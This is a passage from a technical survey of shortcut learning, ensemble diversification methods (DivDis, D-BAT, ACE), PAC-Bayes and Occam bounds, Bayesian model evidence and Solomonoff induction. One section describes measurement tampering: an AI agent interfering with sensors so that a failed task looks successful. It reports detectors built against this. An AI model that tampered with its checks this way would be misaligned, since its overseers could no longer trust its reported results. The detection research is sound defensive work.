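Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble hardly helped, because neither member had learned to rely on the bird. The comparison with Teney and colleagues' method is less informative, because that method was designed for larger collections of models and computes its penalty on the training images, whereas DivDis trained on unlabelled images that included birds on mismatched backgrounds. DivDis also used 16 labelled target images to choose between its heads.

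Access to unlabelled images matters for the collages too. With four heads, DivDis reached 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on objects, similar to 16 models trained with the gradient penalty. When Lee and colleagues doubled the resolution of the images, models trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digit, while DivDis performed about as well as before. But on the original collages, 96 models trained with the gradient penalty and no unlabelled images had done better than DivDis on every part except the digit.

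DivDis did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The usual version includes some training examples that contradict the shortcut, which methods can learn from. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, while Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, reached 81.1%. But Just Train Twice needed subgroup labels to tune its settings. When its developers tuned it on average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0% under the same kind of tuning.

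Lee and colleagues also made four versions of CelebA, each with a different feature as the label and another, completely correlated with it, as the shortcut. DivDis beat the rival methods on three of them. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, it reached 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training. Ordinary training already did fairly well there, so the network probably didn't depend much on the shortcut, and making the heads differ helped less.

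DivDis produced a smaller gain in a medical example where the shortcut arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the tube doctors used to treat it, so a network can learn to look for the tube. For patients without a tube, who matter most because nobody has treated them yet, DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

D-BAT's results also depend on the task. On images that combine a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, the better of two models reached 73.3% accuracy, while ordinary training was no better than guessing. On tissue slides from a hospital not included in training, accuracy in detecting cancer rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. On photographs of household and office objects, accuracy hardly changed.

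These results used unlabelled data from the test distribution. When the unlabelled images combined digits with other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. Accuracy on the hospital slides fell only to 88.8% when the unlabelled slides came from a different hospital.

### The wrong unlabelled data

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT while varying the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label. This share is 0.5 for the mixed photographs in the earlier table and 0 for the mismatched ones.

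On images combining digits with photographs, DivDis worked best when the shortcut and the true label were unrelated in the unlabelled data (a ratio of 0.5), and D-BAT when they were always opposed (a ratio of 0). Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other ratios. As the ratio approached 1, both fell to chance accuracy, because the unlabelled data contained almost no examples in which the shortcut and the true label differed. Changing the weight on disagreement or training more candidates did not make up for unsuitable data.

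This is a practical problem because an engineer without target labels usually doesn't know the ratio. If she knew how often the background gave the right answer in the new photographs, she would already know a lot about what the shortcut was and how badly it failed.

The choice of network matters about as much. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with different network designs and pretraining methods. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by between 10 and 20 percentage points, and the best choice for Waterbirds was not the best for the photographs of household and office objects. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which network would work best.

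Adding candidates did not close this gap. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis using its second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, while D-BAT stayed at 57.1%. On the four-part collages, however, Lee and colleagues found that four heads did better than two on every part. Extra heads may therefore help when the data contain several separate predictive features, whereas Waterbirds has only one obvious shortcut.

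These experiments assumed an oracle that picks the best candidate, so poor selection cannot explain their low scores. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of hypotheses can disagree widely while none does better than guessing, so diversity must be combined with a suitable inductive bias.

The best unlabelled data can depend on the network. In another experiment, the researchers built a dataset with two shortcuts, one that a plain multilayer network tends to learn and one that an 18-layer image network (ResNet-18) does. They kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled data for D-BAT.

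| Shortcut that opposes the true label in the unlabelled data | Plain network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the plain network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data. Disagreeing gives the right answers if the first model has learned a shortcut that is always wrong on that data, but if the shortcut is right half the time, constant disagreement is right only half the time.

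### Disagreeing on only some inputs

DivDis and D-BAT apply their rewards to all the unlabelled data. A newer method, ACE, rewards disagreement only on the inputs where the heads already differ most. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the competing rules disagree. For a single shortcut, the mix rate is 1 minus the ratio that Benoit and colleagues varied. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate but doesn't need to know its exact value.

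With two heads, each training step works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled input, calculate the probability that the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel", which is p₁(cow) × p₂(camel), and the probability of the reverse.
2. For each of these two patterns, select the k inputs with the highest probability. The lower bound determines k.
3. Train the heads to give the pattern's answers to those inputs more confidently, and leave the remaining unlabelled inputs alone.

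The loss for the first pattern is −log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel), averaged over its k inputs, and the loss for the reverse pattern has the same form. With 64 unlabelled inputs in a batch, ACE selects 16 inputs for each pattern if the lower bound is 0.5, and 3 if it is 0.1. If the heads' "cow" probabilities for a photograph are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability of the first pattern is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If this is among the k highest, training moves the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel".

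Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules gets the lowest possible loss as long as the bounds for both patterns are not too high. For DivDis this holds only at the mix rate that makes the two rules independent, usually about 0.5, and for D-BAT only at a mix rate of 1. This property is necessary but not sufficient for a loss to reward the right answer. Ordinary training has it too, but two copies of one rule fit the training data as well as the correct pair does.

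Results on six datasets with complete correlation were consistent with the proofs. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. These scores average the accuracy on both rules, and the researchers used test labels to match each head to a rule.

They also used the standard version of Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training images are mismatched. They again matched the heads with test labels.

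| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

The three-point gap in worst-group accuracy between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. ACE is clearly better only at producing a second head that recognises the background, which is useful to someone who wants to see both candidates. On the same version of Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues had reported between 81% and 86% for DivDis. They tuned their settings on labelled target data, while Daniels and colleagues did not, which may explain part of the difference.

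ACE has also had an early test on measurement tampering, a problem in AI safety. Suppose sensors report whether an AI agent has completed a task, and the agent can interfere with them so that a failure looks like a success. A detector trained on cases without tampering could learn to recognise real success or merely to predict the sensor readings, and the training data don't distinguish the two.

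Daniels and colleagues trained language models to detect tampering in two artificial settings. They set ACE to look for one kind of disagreement, where the sensors indicate success but the task has failed. In the first setting, which involves guarding a diamond, ACE's AUC was within one percentage point of the best existing detector's. In the second, which uses generated stories, ACE clearly beat the simple baselines and DivDis but not the best detector, which looks for contradictions between sensors. ACE did not use the possibly falsified readings, so it might still work if an agent tampered with all of them consistently.

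The user still has to choose the lower bound. A bound above the true mix rate forces the heads to disagree on inputs where the rules agree, so Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and taking the highest one that does not noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. They used test results to help choose the cut-off for a noticeable increase, so it may not work on other problems. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the labelled data.

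### Diversity without a separate dataset

Suitable unlabelled data are often unavailable. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead apply D-BAT's loss to the training examples that the ensemble finds hardest. Each example's disagreement term has the weight

weight = ensemble's loss on the example / (average loss in the batch)²

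If the average loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8. Early in training, when the average might be 2, an example with a loss of 8 has a weight of only 2. Dividing by the squared average therefore keeps the disagreement term small until the ensemble has learned something.

Comparing every pair of models in a large ensemble would take a lot of computation, because 50 models form 1,225 pairs. The method instead compares one random pair per batch and trains only the last two layers of each network. These two measures made it practical to train on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, averaging 50 such models gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size and 37.9% for a single model.

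The new method sometimes made models disagree where disagreement wasn't useful. A standard ensemble of five models gave an average of 1.05 different answers per image for ordinary ImageNet photographs. One version of the new method gave 5.00, so at most one of its five models could be right about almost any photograph. Another version gave 1.36 for these photographs and more than four for pictures of things outside ImageNet's categories, which is closer to what a user would want.

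Hard training examples can help only if they contain evidence against the shortcut. When animal and background are completely correlated, the training photographs contain no such evidence, so rewarding disagreement on them cannot separate the animal rule from the background rule.

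## Why does a prior make the choice easier?

A set of candidates can be very diverse and still contain nothing useful. Benoit and colleagues prove that with two classes and n new inputs, there can be 2n − 1 candidates that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the new inputs. None of these candidates is right on more than half of the new inputs. The proof uses the Hadamard code, an error-correcting code that exists whenever n is a power of two.

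For n = 4, the code consists of four labellings and their complements. The table counts the right answers when the truth is ++++.

| Labelling | Right answers | Complement | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++++ | 4 | −−−− | 0 |
| ++−− | 2 | −−++ | 2 |
| +−+− | 2 | −+−+ | 2 |
| +−−+ | 2 | −++− | 2 |

Any two of the eight labellings agree on two inputs or on none. The seven other than ++++ are the theorem's 2n − 1 candidates, and none is more accurate than a coin toss. The construction works for any other truth, because reversing the label of one input in all eight labellings doesn't change how often any two of them agree. A similar result holds for some larger numbers of classes. With three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 candidates, no two of which agree on more than three inputs and none of which is right on more than three.

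The theorem shows that such sets exist but doesn't guarantee that a training method will find one. The candidates that DivDis and D-BAT find are far from arbitrary. Benoit and colleagues labelled data with a candidate's answers, trained two new networks on those labels and counted how often the two agreed on further inputs. On Waterbirds the networks agreed 55% of the time for random labels, 84% for the true labels and 91% for the DivDis candidates, so the candidates were rules that this kind of network learns easily. Yet the better DivDis candidate had a worst-group accuracy of only 28.9%. When the network was first pretrained on ImageNet, agreement was similar, at 86%, but worst-group accuracy rose to 81.3%, because pretraining supplied the preference for the right kind of rule that diversity alone lacked.

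A prior expresses such a preference as numbers. Suppose the four new inputs are photographs of cows on sand, and + means "cow". The animal rule gives ++++, the background rule gives −−−−, and the other six labellings each mix + and −. If all eight have equal weight, the predictive probability of "cow" is 0.5 for every photograph. If the prior instead gives weights of 0.3 to the animal rule, 0.1 to the background rule and 0.01 to each of the others, the probability is 0.33/0.46 = 0.72, and the most probable answer is right for all four photographs. Swapping the first two weights lowers the probability to 0.13/0.46 = 0.28, which makes the most probable answer wrong for all four. The prior breaks the tie in both cases, but the calculation does not show whether it favours the right rule.

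### The Occam bound

A prior also provides a guarantee that holds even if its preferences are wrong. Let P(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h, m the number of training examples and δ a small probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m )

This is the Occam bound, after William of Ockham's principle of preferring simpler explanations. The table shows the added term for δ = 0.05.

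| Prior weight P(h) | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The proof, which *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) sets out, takes three steps:

1. Take one hypothesis, fixed before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²).
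2. Allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ × P(h). Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to this and solving for ε gives the added term in the bound.
3. The probability that at least one hypothesis fails is no greater than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. The prior weights add up to at most 1, so this sum is at most δ.

Because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, a learner can look at the data before choosing one. But it must fix the prior before seeing the data, or it could give all the weight to whichever hypothesis happened to fit. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, stresses that the theory assumes no relationship between the prior and the process that generates the data. The bound therefore holds even with a poor prior, though it is loose for the hypotheses that fit.

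With M hypotheses of equal weight, ln 1/P(h) is ln M, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes to having to learn which of M predictors is best. An unrestricted learner has 2ᴺ hypotheses for N possible inputs and two classes. When N is at least m, the added term is at least 0.59. This exceeds the error rate of a coin toss, so the bound guarantees nothing, which agrees with the earlier counting argument.

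An unequal prior can reduce the number of examples needed for some hypotheses. McAllester's tutorial considers rules with adjustable weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits. For example, a rule with 963 weights, the size of the small network in the turbulence study, has 15,408 bits in total at 16 bits per weight. A flat prior gives every setting of those bits a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁴⁰⁸, so it takes about 534,000 examples to bring the added term down to 0.1. With a prior that favours rules with few non-zero weights, a rule with 20 of them needs only about 18,000 examples. This prior doesn't help if fitting the data requires all 963 weights to be non-zero.

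The square root also makes the bound looser than necessary for hypotheses that make no training mistakes. For these, McAllester's version bounds the true error by 2(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/m. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.02 for a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and 0.14 for 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### From one hypothesis to a weighted set

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this guarantee to a weighted set of hypotheses, such as a posterior or an ensemble. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let Q be the weights that a learner chooses after seeing the data. One version, given in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), is

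average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln 2m/δ) / 2m )

Both averages use the weights in Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q has moved from the prior. van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) explains the main idea as a continuous version of step 3 in the proof above.

Suppose 2⁹⁰ hypotheses fit 1,000 examples perfectly and each has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The Occam bound limits the error of any one of them to 0.19. Their combined prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰, so if Q divides its weight equally among them, the divergence is only ln 2¹⁰ = 6.9. Their average error is then at most 0.09. A learner can therefore get a good guarantee from many hypotheses that each have a low prior weight, if their combined weight is large. If Q consists of a single hypothesis, the divergence is ln 1/P(h), as in the Occam bound, but the resulting bound is slightly looser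 than Occam's. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) explains why for a related pair of bounds.

The bound covers the average error of the hypotheses, not the error of their weighted majority vote. But whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is on wrong hypotheses, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the average.

Some familiar methods reappear here as ways of reducing the bound. If the prior is a bell curve of width 1 around zero for each weight of a network, and Q is the same bell curve centred on the trained weights, the divergence is half the sum of the squared weights. The usual penalty on large weights therefore keeps Q close to the prior. McAllester also derives the best Q for a version of the bound with a tuning constant λ:

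Q(h) ∝ P(h) × e^(−mistakes/λ)

With λ = 1, every additional training mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by about 2.7.

### The guarantee covers only the training distribution

All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a prior gives the background rule a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and the animal rule 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and both fit 1,000 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The Occam bound then limits the background rule's error to 7% and the animal rule's to 19%. Both limits are correct for further photographs from the same pastures and deserts, where neither rule makes mistakes. But the background rule is wrong on every photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The bound still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality compares the training error only with the error on the distribution that supplied the examples.

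When the target distribution differs from the training distribution, the prior's preference among the rules that fit the training data must be right. Bayes' rule offers only a weak guarantee, which is that the correct rule's weight cannot fall if the labels contain no mistakes. For example, a correct rule with a prior weight of 0.3 has a posterior weight of at least 0.3, because Bayes' rule divides by the total prior weight of the rules that fit the data, which is at most 1. But the correct rule's weight relative to any other rule that fits does not change.

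A preference for simple rules can't be taken for granted either. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) reviews the history of Occam's razor in physics and statistics and cites the biologist Francis Crick. Crick thought simplicity was a useful guide in physics but a dangerous one in biology, where physicists tend to look for theories that are too neat.

### The Occam factor

So far, the simple hypotheses have needed a larger prior weight to be preferred. Bayesian methods can also favour a simple *model* without giving it a higher prior. A model is a family of hypotheses with a prior over them. It is scored by its marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the average likelihood of its hypotheses under that prior. A model's probabilities for all possible datasets must add up to 1, so a flexible model that spreads them over many datasets can't assign a high probability to each.

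The four kinds of photograph allow 16 rules, of which 4 use only the animal and 4 use only the background. Rules within the same model have equal weight.

| Labels seen | Animal-only model | Background-only model | All 16 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, camel on sand | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All four kinds, labelled by animal | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |

With labels for all four kinds, the evidence favours the animal-only model over the unrestricted one by 4 to 1, although both contain the correct rule. When animal and background are completely correlated, all three models have the same evidence. The automatic preference for simplicity therefore does not solve the shortcut problem, since a model that uses only the background is as simple as one that uses only the animal.

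For models with adjustable parameters, MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, gives an approximation:

evidence ≈ likelihood of the best fit × (posterior width / prior width)

The Occam factor is the ratio of the width of a parameter's plausible range after seeing the data to its width before. If the width shrinks from 100 to 1, the factor is 0.01. With two such parameters it is 0.0001, so the second parameter must improve the fit a hundredfold to be worth having.

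Fowlie works through an example that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Under the quadratic law, a falling ball covers a distance of ut + ½at² in time t, and a rival cubic law adds a term ct³. After four measurements, the evidence favours the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. Most of this comes from the third measurement, which contributes a factor of about 18. The first two measurements roughly determine the quadratic law's two parameters, so it makes a sharp prediction for the third, while the cubic law still allows a wide range.

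This calculation gave c a prior standard deviation of 50 m/s³. If the prior instead keeps c far below 1 m/s³, the two laws make almost the same predictions and the evidence favours neither, even though the cubic law has an extra parameter. A wide prior might suit a fluttering sheet of paper, while a narrow one might suit a slight drift in the strength of gravity. The Occam factor penalises a model for the range of data its prior allows, however many parameters it has. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) points out that the prior therefore defines which kind of complexity counts, and that this definition may not suit the task.

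### Should the evidence choose the model?

MacKay proposed using the evidence to choose the size of a neural network and the strength of its penalty on large weights. This method needs no separate test set, so all the data can go into training. In his experiment with a hundred networks on one problem, the evidence tracked the test error very closely. When he forced all the weights to share a single penalty, which suited the problem poorly, the evidence tracked the test error much less closely.

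Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, accept the evidence as a test between fixed hypotheses. For example, general relativity allowed very few orbits for Mercury and the observed one was among them, whereas rival explanations, such as an undiscovered planet, could have accommodated many orbits. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence answers the wrong question when an engineer wants to know which model will predict best *after* training. The log evidence is a sum with one term for each example:

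ln p(D) = ln p(first example) + ln p(second, given the first) + … + ln p(last, given all the others)

The early terms of the evidence measure how well the model predicts after seeing almost no data, and they count as much as the later terms. A model that starts with a vague prior but learns quickly can therefore have low evidence and still predict well.

To demonstrate this, they generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model, giving odds of about 65 billion to 1 against it. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better once it was given about 50 points, but the three-frequency model still had higher evidence up to 297 points.

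The larger model's prior was part of the problem. It gave all nine waves the same expected strength, but in the data the higher frequencies were much weaker. With a prior that matched this pattern, the nine-frequency model predicted well at every sample size. One could argue that the evidence correctly reflected a bad prior. Lotfi and colleagues can answer that after 50 data points the bad prior no longer affected the predictions, which were nearly identical to those of the corrected model.

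They found the same mismatch among 25 image-recognition networks. When the prior kept the weights small, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. Widening the prior reversed this relationship, although it hardly changed their accuracy. This second result counts less against the principle, because nobody can compute the exact evidence for such networks. The researchers used the Laplace approximation, which heavily penalises networks for having many weights. Other approximations also have faults. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (2026) reports that the approximation used in variational inference does not always favour the simpler model, and examines the problem in linear regression.

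As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms and score a model only on the later examples. Selecting models by this conditional score gave the correct nine-frequency model. For the image networks, the score rose with accuracy under both wide and narrow priors, except when the networks were large and overconfident. Fong and Holmes (2019) had recommended something similar in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. They proved that the log evidence is equivalent to cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, averaged over every possible size of the test part. This average includes tests in which the model has trained on nothing, which is why the log evidence depends so heavily on the prior.

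Defenders of the evidence reply by citing PAC-Bayes. The log evidence equals the posterior's average log-likelihood minus its divergence from the prior, so high evidence means that the posterior fits the data well while staying close to the prior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that a model with high evidence is guaranteed to perform well on new data if the Bayesian inference is exact, but calls the debate far from concluded. A model with a worse guarantee may still predict better, so the guarantees don't establish which of two models is better. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR that responds to Lotfi and colleagues, concludes that the right score depends on the context and goals of the task.

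None of these scores helps when the correlation is complete, because every term comes from training examples. As in the earlier empirical Bayes example, a model with only the background rule scores as well as one that also has the animal rule.

### A prior over all programs

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for every problem. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, which can run any program. A program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ, the probability that random bits fed to the machine begin with that program. A program of 10 bits therefore has 2⁹⁰ times the weight of one of 100 bits. To predict how a sequence continues, one takes the programs whose output begins with that sequence and adds up their weights for each possible next symbol.

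The Occam bound uses the same idea on a smaller scale. McAllester notes that one can always set P(h) to 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits needed to write h down. The weights 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the earlier table then belong to rules that take 10 and 100 bits to describe.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the main argument for such a prior. Suppose a predictor averages over many other predictors, one of which has prior weight w. The average assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that this member assigns to it, because that product is one of the terms in the sum. If loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned, the average's total loss on any sequence exceeds the member's by at most log₂ 1/w bits. For example, if w is 2⁻¹⁰, the excess is at most 10 bits, the loss from ten 50/50 predictions, however long the sequence is.

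Unlike the Occam bound, this result doesn't require the inputs to come from one distribution, so it still holds when the photographs change from pastures to beaches. But it assumes that the predictor is told the correct answer after each prediction. It also limits only the total loss, so the predictor could incur all 10 bits on the first few photographs of cows in the desert.

Solomonoff's prior includes every computable predictor, so its predictions eventually become right for any sequence that a program can generate. No program can compute these predictions exactly. Sterkenburg proves this with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence.

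### Simplicity depends on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that in language A the animal rule takes 10 bits and the background rule takes 20, so the prior favours the animal rule by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, to 1. Language B has a one-bit command for the background rule. It can run any program written in A if a 50-bit translator is added, so the animal rule takes 60 bits. In B, the prior favours the background rule by 2⁵⁹ to 1.

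The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary words. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

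*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) states this objection mathematically. For any finite set of hypotheses, the relative weights in a Solomonoff prior depend entirely on the language, and the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data. The paper also argues that no language can be singled out as the right one, because each is the simplest when simplicity is measured in that language.

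Defenders first point to the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so switching languages lengthens a description by at most the length of a translator, which is 50 bits in the example. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine therefore matters only for short sequences. It adds that one can always make the sequence long by putting existing knowledge, even all of science, in front of the data. Sterkenburg replies that for any particular sequence, someone can still choose a machine that gives a completely different probability. More data help only if they distinguish the hypotheses, which more cows on grass do not. Existing knowledge could help more, since it includes facts about cows in other places, but then the extra information is what distinguishes the hypotheses.

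Another defence treats Solomonoff's method as an ideal that usable, computable programs approximate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders can't combine this with the previous answer. That answer relies on long-run convergence to make the choice of language harmless, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

Some researchers have tried to find a better machine or to avoid choosing one. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe as the machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and averages over them. The paper proves that if the average includes all universal machines, the result belongs to the same class of priors as before. Someone still has to choose the weights, and with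 unsuitable weights the average can favour the background rule as strongly as language B does.

According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He wanted to keep the choice of machine because he saw it as a way to include what the learner already knows.

### Does a prior only move the assumption?

If the prior has to contain the right preference, a critic can say that it only renames the problem of generalisation. Sterkenburg largely agrees about Solomonoff's version. The proof that the average does nearly as well as each of its members requires only that each member has some positive weight, so it doesn't depend on simplicity and works equally well if long programs have more weight than some short ones. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior also gives almost no guidance, because any computable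 learning method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine.

Yet moving the assumption into a prior has practical advantages. People can read a prior, argue about it and calculate the consequences of a different one, as Fowlie does with the cubic law. Evidence can also correct a mistaken prior, but not a fixed restriction. Mitchell's learner could consider only conjunctions, so if the true rule about Aldo was not a conjunction, no number of examples would have led to it. If a prior had instead given other rules a combined weight of one in a million, about 20 bits of evidence in their favour could have offset it, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

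Sterkenburg advises working out which kinds of data suit a method's assumptions. This is easier when someone has written the prior down than when it is implicit in a network's design and training.

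## Which generalisations do neural networks favour, and can that be changed?

Researchers can measure the prior of an ordinary neural network, even though nobody writes it down. They set the weights at random many times and record the function that the network computes each time. The share of draws that give a particular function is an estimate of that function's prior probability.

### Random weights mostly give simple functions

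Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

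A few functions came up again and again. The probability of the function in place r of the ranking was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

This gives the most common function a probability of 1.1%, whereas a flat prior would give every function about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If the formula holds for the whole ranking, the most and least common functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest are extrapolated.

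The researchers measured a function's complexity by applying a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) to its list of outputs. A list of 128 zeros compresses very well, while the results of 128 coin tosses hardly compress at all. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

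There is a theoretical reason to expect this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of function f, and a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. At most 1,024 functions can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of them from a list. So if the network's design is easy to describe, any frequent function has a short description. The argument does not prove that a network favours some functions over others, and some simple functions could still be rare, so the measurements are still needed.

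### Outweighing the number of complex functions

These measurements don't prove that the preference for simplicity makes networks generalise. Testing that requires changing the preference and checking whether generalisation changes too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to change it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using the same problem with 128 inputs but a ten-layer network whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped curve. When they drew the random weights from a wider bell curve, the network computed complex functions more often.

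They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, networks with narrow starting weights (a standard deviation of 1) made far fewer mistakes than networks with wide ones (a standard deviation of 8). On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner with no bias, which picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, did no better than guessing.

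The networks with wide starting weights still favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This preference was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity K, which is roughly 2ᴷ. Suppose each function has a prior weight of 2^(−αK), where α sets the strength of the preference. The table gives the combined weight of all functions at each level of complexity.

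| Complexity K | Number of functions | Combined weight, α = 1 | Combined weight, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2¹⁰ | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 2⁵⁰ | 1 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 1,048,576 |

With α = 1, the drop in each function's prior probability as complexity rises exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions. The networks with narrowly distributed starting weights came close to this, since the total prior probability of the functions was nearly the same at every level of complexity. With α = 0.8, each simple function is still more probable than each complex one, but a function drawn at random from the prior will almost always be complex because there are so many more complex functions.

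The measured prior also helps predict what trained networks learn. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 64 examples, this probability is 0.0012 if ε is 10% and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ if it is 50%. The researchers multiplied this likelihood by the prior at each level of complexity. The result captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for three targets and several training set sizes.

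On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, drawing the starting weights from a wider range and adding layers also increased the test error. These problems are too large for the full calculation, so the results show only a similar pattern. The researchers could weaken the preference for simplicity but not strengthen it much, so it remains unclear whether the preference in ordinary networks has the ideal strength.

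### Does training follow the prior?

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss rather than drawing random weights until some fit the data, so it could in principle favour quite different functions from those the prior favours.

Two earlier papers suggested that it might not. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), a posterior sample is more likely to come from a broad valley of the loss than from an equally deep narrow one. For example, a valley twice as wide in each of ten directions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume and so 1,024 times the probability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a constant step size keeps moving around the bottom of a valley, and that with suitable settings the points it visits approximate the posterior there. Neither paper establishes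 which valley an ordinary training run will reach.

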